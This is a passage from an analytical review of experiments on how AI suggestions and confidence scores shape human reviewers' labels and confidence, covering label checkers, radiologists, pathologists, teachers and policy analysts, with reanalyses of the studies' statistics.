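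The main weakness is that every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence. Most people started below 80%, so if practice alone made them surer, their confidence would have moved closer to the AI's anyway. Li and colleagues reply that some very confident people became less confident, but a few would do so by chance. A second group working with an AI whose stated confidence averaged 60% would show whether practice or the AI caused the change, because their confidence should fall if the AI is influencing it.

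*The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment that was closer to ordinary labelling and did include a group without AI. In it, 458 people classified images with no advice, with an AI's advice, or with both its advice and its certainty. Advice could make people more overconfident in their final decisions, and showing the AI's certainty reduced the effect. This result can be reconciled with the finding that people absorb an AI's confidence if seeing a percentage helps people identify which answers to doubt and also shifts how sure they feel in general. A labelling project that shows confidence scores might get both effects.

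### Whether self-confidence decides who overrules

Self-confidence affects the quality of the labels if people use it to decide when to overrule the classifier. Chong, Zhang and colleagues found in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022) that people's confidence in themselves, not in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. They also found that people often wrongly blamed themselves and kept relying on an AI that performed badly.

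*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), the same team's description of its data, explains the procedure. A hundred people solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and received feedback on it. They rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI only after the feedback. The AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time in one part of the experiment and 20% in the other, and the order of the two parts differed between groups.

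In this procedure, the cycle could start when a player follows a bad suggestion, learns that the move was poor and becomes less sure of her own chess, which makes her more inclined to follow the next suggestion. But the chess players rated their confidence after hearing the result, so their ratings combine the effects of disagreement and failure. Most label reviewers never hear the result, so the cycle could start for them only if they treated the disagreement itself as evidence of failure, as TACA's users tended to do.

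Another experiment is described in PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*. It also found that people's confidence predicted whether they changed their answer, and did so almost three times as strongly as the answer's correctness. People switched in about half of the trials where they had low confidence, but in only 16% of the trials where they were wrong. They also felt less confident and switched more often when they believed their partner was a machine, although they performed no worse.

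If people overrule a classifier when they feel sure, they should get better at deciding when to overrule it once their confidence matches their accuracy. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three studies using the same kind of income task. The studies recorded confidence only before the AI's answer, so the results can show who switched answers but not whether seeing the AI's answer made people more or less confident.

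To measure calibration, the researchers grouped each person's answers by stated confidence and compared that confidence with the percentage of correct answers in each group. If someone gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets seven right, and ten with 60% confidence and gets six right, the gaps are 20 points and zero. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, 10 points.

In the first study, 94 people judged 20 profiles with an AI that was right on 15. Those with a larger calibration error more often gave a wrong final answer, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). These correlations are weaker support than they look, because someone who is bad at the task but doesn't know it will have a large calibration error and many wrong final answers whatever the AI's advice.

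The third study came closer to a causal test. Before working with the AI, 57 of its 117 participants judged 20 extra profiles, learned the right answers and saw charts comparing their confidence with their accuracy. The other 60 saw only a few demonstrations first. The trained group was better calibrated and rejected fewer correct suggestions. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident, but they were no better at resisting wrong suggestions.

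They had also practised on 20 more profiles and seen the answers. Their first guesses were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, so much of the gain in final accuracy may have come from knowing more about incomes. Ma and colleagues also used a stricter measure and found no significant improvement in accuracy on the profiles where the person had initially disagreed with the AI. To separate practice from calibration, a study could give both groups the extra profiles and answers but show only one group the charts.

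The trained participants switched in 27% of disagreements. That rate is defensible for people who are slightly more accurate than the machine, because they would be right in a little over half of their disagreements. However, the trained group made more errors than the other group when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Both happen sometimes even with a well-calibrated AI, and a reviewer who decides by comparing confidence will then choose badly.

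### Doctors who reread images with an AI's answer

Doctors who read medical images make decisions much like a label reviewer's, but with more training and more at stake. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents to read 112 breast examinations. The residents rated each breast from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they read the images again, this time seeing their earlier answers and the level of suspicion an AI had assigned. This produced 2,230 pairs of readings.

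Residents changed the category in 216 readings (9.7%) and changed only their confidence in another 325 (14.6%), so a study of changed categories alone would have missed more than half of the revised readings. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57.

Confidence rose more than accuracy. The share of readings given a confidence of 4 or 5 went from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists went from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the changed categories, 131 moved closer to the experts' answer and 80 moved further away. The residents did improve on the most serious cases, placing 82.3% of the breasts that experts had put in category 4 or 5 into one of those categories, up from 72.0%.

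Residents were most open to influence when they were unsure. They changed the category in 27.0% of readings with an initial confidence of 2, compared with 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5. The changes usually matched the direction of the AI's output. When it reported no findings, residents lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times. When it reported high suspicion, they raised it 63 times and lowered it 3 times.

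For 83% of the readings in which only confidence changed, residents gave as their reason that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. Cîrlig and colleagues suggest that this may be passive reassurance. But the only other options were an overlooked finding and "other/unclear". Residents could not choose "the AI agreed with me", which is the most natural reason to keep a label and feel surer of it. Some who said they trusted the AI over their own judgement may therefore have meant only that it agreed with them.

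Nobody reread the images without the AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing them twice. The published results also don't separate the confidence ratings by whether the AI was right. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors' and medical students' average confidence about images of eardrums rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale when they had help from a fictitious AI. The most experienced were the most confident both times.

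Two other studies do compare confidence in right and wrong answers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental students, general dentists and dental radiologists identified the stage of early tooth decay. Without AI, all three groups were more confident when they were right. With AI, they became more confident whether they were right or wrong. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed among students and general dentists, so their confidence became less useful as a warning that they might be mistaken. The gap remained clearer among radiologists.

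*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports how often examiners changed their answers about Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They changed from a wrong answer to a right one 91 times, and from a right answer to a wrong one 31 times.

| Change of answer | Group | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | Non-experts | 3.37 | 4.07 |
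| Wrong to right | Experts | 3.77 | 4.94 |
| Right to wrong | Non-experts | 2.65 | 3.10 |
| Right to wrong | Experts | 3.10 | 5.10 |

Only the overall increase for changes from wrong to right (3.44 to 4.23) was statistically significant. The most worrying figure is the 5.10 for experts who gave up a right answer, but it is based on only some of 31 cases. Examiners were also initially less sure of the right answers they later abandoned than of the wrong ones they corrected, so at least in those cases, their initial doubt was a poor guide to where they needed help.

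The best evidence on doctors who overruled the software is about their answers, not their confidence. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists examine 115 slides of throat tissue with and without AI, at least two weeks apart and in random order. With AI, the pathologists disagreed with its diagnosis in 32% of cases, and around 30% of those disagreements corrected a mistake by the AI. The other disagreements include cases where the AI was right and cases where both were wrong, which was possible because there were four diagnoses to choose from.

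Pathologists using the AI missed an invasive cancer 35 times in 312 readings. In 19 of those the AI had missed it too, always with a low confidence score. Less experienced pathologists followed its badly wrong answers, while two specialists chose a diagnosis closer to cancer. In another 15 the AI had correctly diagnosed cancer, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist overruled it and called the tissue high-grade dysplasia, the most serious precancerous stage. Advice to trust their own judgement more would have prevented the first kind of miss but encouraged the second, and advice to trust it less would have done the reverse.

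Experience seems to partly protect radiologists against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review article, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists believed that suggested BI-RADS categories came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

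Doctors can also keep the right label and still act on the machine's answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents read breast images alongside wrong estimates of risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A confidence rating might have revealed doubt that their labels could not show.

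### Which disagreements deserved doubt

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study of mammograms in Singapore, counts who was right in each disagreement. This makes it possible to work out warranted doubt without the assumption that the formula in the first section needs, about whether people and machines make the same mistakes. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

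| Reader | Disagreements | Reader right, all disagreements | Reader right when only the reader suspected cancer | Reader right when only the AI suspected cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 319 | 45% | 80% | 33% |
| Senior residents | 380 | 37% | 72% | 28% |
| Junior residents | 838 | 33% | 63% | 27% |

Experience mattered, but the direction of the disagreement mattered more. A junior resident who saw a cancer that the AI had not marked was right 63% of the time, while a consultant who saw no cancer where the AI had marked one was right a third of the time. The exact shares depend on how common cancer was in the sample, so they don't transfer to other clinics or other labelling tasks. But they show why people may need to ask how often they are right in each kind of disagreement, rather than in all disagreements together. A reviewer of customer messages might likewise be reliable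 when she spots a complaint the classifier missed but unreliable when she rejects one it flagged.

This casts some doubt on the 67 times that Cîrlig's residents lowered a category after the AI reported no findings. If their AI resembled the one in Singapore, residents who suspected something it hadn't marked were more often right than wrong. They also had three-dimensional images that the AI did not analyse, which gave them another reason to keep their suspicion. Some of those suspicions will still have been false alarms, and the study does not give the experts' verdict on the 67 separately.

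### Labelling first as a safeguard

People who answer before seeing the machine's answer still sometimes give up right answers. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led residents to correct their first diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to reject a right one in 1.5%. About 73% of those changes were improvements, compared with 75% among the endoscopists and 61% of the changed categories among Cîrlig's residents. None of these three comparisons included a group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so they can't show how many more right answers people would have lost without making their own judgement first.

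Labelling first reliably keeps a record of the person's judgement, which is valuable because people and machines tend to go wrong on different items. For *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected labels for 4,800 images from several classifiers and from people, who rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The underlying scores of a person and a classifier had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people. A statistical model that combined a person's answer with a classifier's was therefore often more accurate than one that combined two people's or two classifiers' answers. A project could combine answers this way without asking the person to reconsider, which would remove the opportunity to be persuaded.

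Reviewers' confidence ratings may be influenced by the machine even when their first labels are not. In Li's experiment, what people had seen on earlier profiles had already shifted their confidence in their first answers. This caused problems in the condition where the computer adopted the more confident answer, because people with worse calibration ended up in less accurate teams (a correlation of −0.43). A project that weights first labels by confidence would do better to collect them before reviewers have seen any of the machine's scores.

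Asking for confidence may also change how people label. The closest evidence is Ma's second study, in which 241 people did the income task without AI. One group had to explain why they might be wrong, another bet up to ten coins on each answer, and a third had the training session with feedback. All three were more accurate than the control group, but the betting group was not significantly better calibrated. Betting on an answer is like rating your confidence in it with a little money at stake, so asking about confidence can probably make people more careful. But the control group also rated its confidence on every item, so the study can't isolate the effect of being asked. A labelling project could easily test this by asking for confidence on a random half of the items and comparing how often people overrule the machine in each half.

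The same study suggests that people's own view of their calibration is unreliable. The control group was the worst calibrated. People who had explained their possible errors or received feedback were better calibrated, yet they considered their self-confidence less appropriate than the control group considered its own. Explaining possible errors improved calibration, but people found it more mentally demanding than the alternatives.

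Ma and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an independent judgement first may not suit work that prioritises efficiency. They did not measure the extra time, but if labelling from scratch takes almost 1.7 times as long as correcting, as in the sentence-marking study, an item that takes 10 seconds to correct would take about 17 to label. Comparing the result with the machine label and rating confidence twice might add 3 more seconds, so labelling first would double the time per item and cancel the saving that led the project to use a classifier.

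Applying the procedure to a random tenth of the items would raise the average time only from 10 seconds to 11. It would show how often reviewers change their answer to match the classifier's and how sure they are when they don't, though it would not protect the other nine tenths of the items. Checking the sampled items against an answer key would also show how accurate reviewers are unaided and in which kinds of disagreement they should trust themselves.

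## Effort, attitudes to AI and the errors reviewers leave standing

A reviewer may leave a wrong label in place because she doubts her own reading, or because she is fairly sure the label is wrong but decides that changing it isn't worth the trouble. Beck and colleagues (see the first section) tested the second possibility in an experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers, who checked emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People rejected fewer figures if they had to type in the right one each time, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors.

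The researchers recorded what people marked and how long they took, but not how confident they were, so the results can't show whether people who accepted a wrong figure were unsure of themselves.

### The task and the eight conditions

Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a suggested figure for one year and one "scope". Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as business travel. Annotators marked the figure as correct or incorrect, using a short list of rules at the bottom of the screen. No AI was involved; the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the correct figures, which served as the answer key.

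Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three were meant to give people an impression of the AI, and only the other seven counted towards the results. The AI's suggestions were wrong for four of those seven tables and right for three. The researchers varied three things at random, which gave eight groups of about 350 people.

| What varied | Half of the annotators | The other half |
|---|---|---|
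| First three suggestions | All right | All wrong |
| After marking a suggestion as wrong | Nothing more to do | Had to type the correct figure |
| Pay | £1.95 | £1.95, plus £0.75 for the most accurate 10% |

The hypotheses came from research on people who check the coding of survey answers with the original codes in view. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that such checkers miss at least half of the errors, so the problem is older than language models. Beck and colleagues take four principles from this work:

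- People try to save mental effort, so they may accept an answer without examining it.
- They use shortcuts, such as relying on a first impression.
- Liking a source, or thinking it competent, can override their reasoning.
- They expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume there is a reason for its answer.

The first three principles led to the hypotheses about typing, early errors and attitudes to AI. The researchers added the bonus as a possible remedy. They did not test the fourth principle because they had no way to observe what annotators assumed about the system. This is unfortunate because the fourth principle is the one most closely related to self-doubt, and TACA's users seemed to follow it.

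### What changed when people had to type a correction

People who had to type the right figure marked fewer suggestions as wrong than people who only had to flag errors. They left more wrong figures in place but changed fewer right ones, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. Beck and colleagues describe this as a weak tendency to save work by underreporting errors.

Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis containing an earlier version of the paper, gives the full regression results, which estimate each factor's effect with the others held fixed. The table below converts the coefficients from log-odds into percentages for one kind of annotator, an Asian American woman under 35 who was relatively sceptical of AI and worked faster than three quarters of the others. The figures are averages over the bonus and first-impression conditions.

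| | Flagging only | Correction required |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions marked as wrong | 56% | 50% |
| Undercorrection | 30% | 35% |
| Overcorrection | 39% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 66% |

In the abstracts of both the preprint and the version published in April 2026, Beck and colleagues stress that people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type a correction. But on these estimates, the fall in overcorrection was larger. Requiring a correction would lower accuracy only if more than about 61% of the suggestions were wrong. In the experiment 57% were, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Most labelling projects use software that is wrong much less often. If their reviewers reacted the same way, requiring a correction would improve the final labels.

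The regression supports the claim about undercorrection. Averaged over all four combinations of the other conditions, the effect is about 0.21, with a standard error of roughly 0.05, and is unlikely to be due to chance. The thesis makes the claim look doubtful because its table reports a coefficient of 0.106 that is not statistically significant. But the model includes interactions between the three conditions, so that coefficient describes only people who had no bonus and saw three correct suggestions first.

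The gain in accuracy is less certain. It was statistically significant in the simple comparison (p = 0.028) but not in the regression, perhaps partly because the regression adjusts for the time people took. Beck mentions that people took longer when they had to make corrections. If the extra time helped them, the adjustment would hide part of the benefit, and it could also exaggerate the rise in undercorrection.

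The overcorrection rate depends heavily on one table, BlackBerry's. The suggestion for it was right, but only 21% of annotators accepted it, because recognising it as right required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only three of the seven suggestions that counted were right, so this table alone adds about 26 percentage points to the rate. If each type of error appeared once among the four wrong suggestions, the published accuracy figures imply an overall overcorrection rate of about 33%, which would mean people wrongly rejected the other two right suggestions only about 10% of the time. The fall in overcorrection may therefore mostly reflect how people handled one confusing table.

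### First impressions and bonuses

Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have held firm views about AI, or may have examined each suggestion afresh.

The contrast between the groups was also weaker than the design suggests, because nobody told annotators which suggestions were wrong. Someone who notices three quarters of errors has about a 42% chance of noticing all three wrong suggestions.

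*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that people bid less to use an AI tool after seeing it make more errors. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. These results don't contradict Beck's, which used a different measure. Someone can think less of a tool and still judge each of its answers by looking at the table in front of her.

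The bonus had no consistent effect either. It may have been too small, since an annotator with a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75 could expect 7.5 pence, about 4% of her pay. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best. Some wrote to say they enjoyed the work, and many took longer than the researchers had expected.

The thesis reports that people who had both the bonus and the requirement to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions than expected from the separate effects of each. Perhaps the bonus made them more cautious about overruling because they feared they would lose it if they typed a wrong figure. But the model included many interactions, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

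### Attitudes to AI

A week before the annotation task, the researchers measured attitudes to AI and automation with six questions on a seven-point scale, in a survey that annotators were not supposed to connect with the task. They had planned to recruit only people who had completed the survey. They invited all 3,187, but only 1,230 (39%) did the task. To reach the sample size they needed, they filled the other 1,554 places with crowdworkers who had never taken the survey, so 56% of the annotators have no attitude score.

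Among those who do, the more sceptical half were more accurate. The regression implies that, for the same kind of annotator as in the table (no bonus, no typing and three right suggestions first), sceptics left 32% of wrong figures in place, compared with 39% for people more favourable to AI. Sceptics also changed more of the right figures, 37% compared with 35%. Overall accuracy was 65% for sceptics and 63% for the others.

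This advantage depends on how often the machine is wrong. If each group kept its error rates from this experiment, sceptics would be more accurate only when more than about 27% of suggestions were wrong. With software that is right nine times in ten, their extra overcorrections would outnumber the extra errors they caught, so a project manager who picked sceptical reviewers because of this experiment could end up with slightly worse labels.

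Both abstracts call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The regression in the thesis doesn't clearly support this.

| Comparison | Coefficient for accuracy | Coefficient for undercorrection |
|---|---|---|
| More favourable to AI vs more sceptical | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Aged 35–54 vs 18–34 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Men vs women | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Black vs Asian American annotators | −0.35 | 0.74 |
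| Second-fastest quarter vs fastest quarter | 0.27 | −0.55 |

Attitudes mattered more than age or sex, but the gap between Black and Asian American annotators was more than twice as large as the gap between attitude groups, and Beck does not explain it. Time spent also mattered more than attitudes, though it is not a demographic factor. The preprint divides attitudes into four groups instead of two, which could produce a larger gap between the extremes. If few annotators were Black, attitudes might also explain more of the overall variation than ethnicity, but neither version includes a measure of how much each explains.

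The missing scores probably did not create the result, because the difference appears among people who all took the survey and came back. But the missing scores make it harder to generalise. The people without scores were about as accurate as the half who favoured AI, and Beck and colleagues think this group best represents the annotators an ordinary project would get. They also worry that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, will overlook errors when checking a model's labels themselves.

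None of this shows that sceptics trusted themselves more. They may have read the tables more carefully, or expected more mistakes and so looked harder for them. Beck's survey included only questions about AI, so we can't tell from it whether self-confidence guided these annotators as it did Chong's chess players.

### Why an accepted error need not come from self-doubt

Annotators probably never recognised many of the errors they left standing. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules, and somebody who misunderstands a rule can accept a wrong figure with complete confidence. Effort can't explain such a large gap, because rejecting any of these errors took the same amount of work. If each type of error appeared once, the rule-based error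 accounted for more than half of all undercorrections.

Effort matters most when people have noticed that something may be wrong. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that the machine label is wrong. Fixing a wrong label is worth 1 to her, spoiling a right one costs 1, and making the change costs c in effort. She should overrule the machine if

p − (1 − p) > c, or p > (1 + c) / 2.

If changing a label takes no effort, a reviewer should overrule it whenever p, her estimate of the probability that it is wrong, is above 50%. If the effort, c, is 0.2, she should do so only above 60%. A reviewer who is 55% sure that a label is wrong will therefore flag it when flagging takes no effort, but leave it when typing a correction takes that much effort, although her opinion of the label and of her own judgement is the same in both cases. Self-doubt instead lowers p. If a mismatch with the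 machine reduces her estimate from 55% to 45%, she will accept the label even when changing it takes no effort, and the record will look the same as if she had left it to avoid typing a correction.

The formula also predicts the pattern in Beck's experiment. When changes take more effort, people make fewer of them, so undercorrection rises and overcorrection falls. But a general loss of confidence would produce the same pattern. To type a correction, the annotator also has to know the right figure, and she may suspect that 533 is wrong without knowing what should replace it. If she accepts it, she may be saving herself some typing or doubting that she can find a better answer.

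In *OmniScribble* (2026), eight people who used AI to turn sketches into animations seem to have made a similar calculation. They accepted most proposals immediately, but five intervened at least once. They preferred to fix small errors by hand, since asking for a new version could destroy parts they liked. *OmniScribble* concludes that frequent acceptance did not necessarily mean passive use. An annotator who accepts 95% of labels may likewise be checking all of them and changing only those worth the effort.

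People may also overrule an AI without being confident in their own judgement. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on how concern for one's image affects the use of AI advice. Treated participants followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, but the answers they replaced its recommendations with were right only about 25% of the time. They may have overruled it to look capable, whatever they privately thought of their own answers.

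To separate effort from self-doubt, researchers could ask people how likely each suggestion is to be wrong before letting them accept or reject it. Half would only have to flag errors, and the other half would have to type a correction. Suppose that, among suggestions people rate as 70% likely to be wrong, the first group rejects 95% and the second 80%. The difference would be due to the extra work, because both groups were equally suspicious. If the second group instead gave lower ratings to the same suggestions, having to produce an answer would have made them less sure that the suggestions were wrong. To find out whether the machine had caused the doubt, the researchers would also need to record people's own answers and confidence before showing them the suggestion, as in the experiments in the previous section.

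Another approach is to make accepting a suggestion as much work as rejecting it. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 65 students had to write a short justification for every AI suggestion on their writing, whether they accepted or rejected it. Four of the eight suggestions were flawed. A labelling project could similarly make everyone type the figure they believe is right, even when it matches the machine's. Accepting a wrong figure would then save no typing, but it could still save searching the table.

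Beck and colleagues propose dividing the work, so that one group only judges the suggestions and another corrects those flagged as wrong. This removes the incentive to accept a label just to avoid typing a correction. The second group would also receive correct labels that the first flagged by mistake, and would need to feel free to restore them.

### When the source changes but the effort does not

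An experiment with teachers comes closer to separating effort from beliefs about the machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was attributed to an AI or a person, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

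The main measure was how far the teacher's revised mark remained from a fair one. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that this gap was 22% larger when a harsh score carried an AI label. The label made no significant difference for lenient scores.

Changing a mark takes the same effort whoever gave it, so the 22% must come from what teachers believed about the source. Effort may still explain some of the error they left in place under both labels. The result doesn't show that teachers doubted themselves, because they may have expected the AI to be accurate. But general faith in AI should have affected lenient scores too. Perhaps teachers see a colleague's harsh mark as an opinion they can dispute, but a machine's as closer to a measurement.

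Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, points to a mismatch between what the teachers said and did. This is compatible with Beck's finding that sceptics catch more errors, because teachers as a group can distrust AI and still leave too many of its errors in place, while the most distrustful among them leave fewer than the rest.

### Wrong labels with and without explanations

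Beck's experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the accepted errors people would have made anyway. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*. In their procedure, a language model labels each text and explains its choice. A second model, the verifier, estimates how likely each label is to be correct, using 150 features of the text, the label and the explanation. People relabel the items with the lowest scores.

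The researchers compared people who saw only the text, people who also saw the model's label, and people who saw both the label and the explanation. In one task, people judged whether the first sentence in a pair from the SNLI collection supports or contradicts the second. In the other, they identified the stance a text takes. According to Megagon Labs, the research group behind the work, people were most accurate on SNLI when they saw both the label and the explanation, but the three groups did not differ significantly on stance.

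The averages hide a difference between right and wrong labels. When the model was right, people did better the more help they had. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate than working alone, and adding the explanation made no difference. This is the kind of evidence for harmful anchoring called for in the first section. Everyone had to enter a final label, so the effort of typing is unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy. People may still have adopted the model's answer to save themselves some thinking, or because they distrusted their own reading when it differed. The published summary reports only accuracy, which can't distinguish these two reasons.

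The result is a problem for Wang's own procedure, which sends people the labels most likely to be wrong, because seeing the label does the most harm on those items. A project could hide the label on the items with the very lowest scores and show it on the others.

Explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The model was right on 60% of the questions.

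| What people saw with the model's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% |
| The model's predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 72.5% |

People who saw only the model's answer recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes. Those who read a language model's explanation recovered most often, so the explanations did more than persuade them to agree. The test was probably small, since all the percentages fit groups of 20 people answering ten questions each. The difference from Wang's result may also come from the material. An LSAT question depends on an argument with several steps, so a written explanation of it has more places to spot a mistake than a sentence or two about why one short statement supports another.

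## Analysts whose own coding moves towards the machine's

An analyst's labels may become more like the machine's because she accepts its labels one at a time without changing how she codes, or because she gradually relies less on her own reading. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts agreed with a language model far more when they could see its suggestions. When two of them then coded a document without suggestions, they agreed with the model about as little as the two experts who had worked unaided first.

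The studies below recorded labels, and most also recorded working times. Some collected annotators' opinions of the software. None measured annotators' confidence in their own coding, so the studies can show reliance on the machine but not whether self-doubt caused it.

### Policy experts and a suggested list of topics

The experts analysed interviews with people who shape AI policy in India. In the first stage, they listed the topics they found. Two worked without GPT-4, while the other two received 22 topics it had suggested and transcripts it had labelled. The unaided experts listed 14 and 21 topics and combined them into a list of 27. The other two listed 14 and 12 and combined them into a list of 12. They mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics and added few of their own.

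The suggestions may not explain all of this difference. Each expert seems to have read a different interview, and with two people in each group, one unusually thorough reader could have a large effect.

All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of the five, "Policing & Surveillance", covered only about 6% of the first set of documents, but the experts adamantly defended it. They were clearly still willing to back their own judgement. However, the unaided pair had identified the five missing topics, so those topics probably would not have made the list if everyone had started from GPT-4's suggestions.

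In the second stage, each expert applied the 20 topics to two new transcripts, one with GPT-4's labels visible and one without them. The transcripts averaged 44 paragraphs, and a paragraph could have several topics. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4 using Cohen's kappa and expressed it as a percentage.

| Expert | Agreement with GPT-4, unaided | Agreement with GPT-4, suggestions shown | Which came first |
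|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 68.9% | Unaided |
| 2 | 36.6% | 70.7% | Unaided |
| 3 | 59.6% | 62.2% | Suggestions |
| 4 | 29.0% | 84.4% | Suggestions |
| Average | 43.9% | 71.5% | |

The average rise was almost 28 points, but the experts reacted very differently. The third hardly moved, while the fourth went from the lowest agreement to the highest. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but their test treats the paragraphs as separate observations, even though all the observations came from the same four people. If each expert counts once, the p-value is about 0.09. All four moved in the same direction, as did the crowdworkers who saw suggested labels, so the effect is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

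The gain in speed is uncertain too. The experts averaged 96.4 words per minute unaided and 225.0 with suggestions, an increase of 133.5%. These averages leave out the fourth expert, who was interrupted throughout the second stage. That expert's recorded speed was higher without suggestions (250.5 words per minute) than with them (207.7). Leaving out these unreliable timings is reasonable, but including them would reduce the increase to about 64%.

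Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. The suggestions very likely caused the higher agreement, since every expert worked both with and without them, but anchoring isn't the only possible explanation. An expert choosing among 20 topics for each paragraph will overlook some, and a suggested label may remind her of one she would have wanted to include. Only one expert coded each transcript unaided, so the study can't show how often two unaided experts agree on the same transcript. If their agreement were also around 44%, GPT-4's labels would differ from an expert's about as much as a colleague's do, and there would be less reason to worry when she accepted one.

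The experts' comments suggest that they grew more comfortable with the software. Thinking aloud as they worked, those who received suggestions at first questioned how general the labels were, but later felt that the labels matched much of their own thinking. After the study, all four wanted such recommendations in future, though concerns about relying on them too much remained. The survey covered only the software, and an expert can come to trust the software more without trusting herself less.

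### Warning analysts about anchoring

Akter, who had worked on the policy study, then led a similar one with an added warning. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six analysts studied 23 school improvement plans written by principals in Missouri. They developed a list of 13 topics from 11 of the plans, then applied it to the other 12 plans. Each analyst coded some plans alone, some with a language model's labels, and some with the labels and a warning.

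The warning included an explanation of anchoring, a statement that researchers had found evidence of it in people who received such suggestions, and a request that analysts be "extra critical". The second-stage results cover five of the six analysts.

| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
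| Words per minute | 73.8 | 71.2 | 89.9 |

Suggestions raised agreement with the model by almost 19 points, and agreement was only two points lower when the suggestions came with the warning. Akter and colleagues conclude that simple warnings are not enough. This is probably right for a general warning like theirs, and Skitka's flight experiment also found that telling people to verify did not reduce errors. But two features of Akter and colleagues' study make it hard to tell how much effect the warning had.

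The first is the order of the work. Every analyst worked first without suggestions, then with them, and received the warning last. By then, the analysts had more practice and had just spent time working with the model's labels. Practice could explain why they were fastest with the warning, although Akter and colleagues suspect that they were relying on the suggestions. If using the suggestions had also made analysts more inclined to accept them, this could have hidden a benefit of the warning.

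The other problem is that the agreement rate counts good and bad suggestions alike. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and an analyst accepts 78 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. If a warning led her to catch half of those 12 errors, her acceptance rate would fall only from 90% to 84%, even though she would be a much better checker. Without an answer key, it is impossible to tell whether a two-point fall means that analysts caught a few more errors or rejected a few more good labels.

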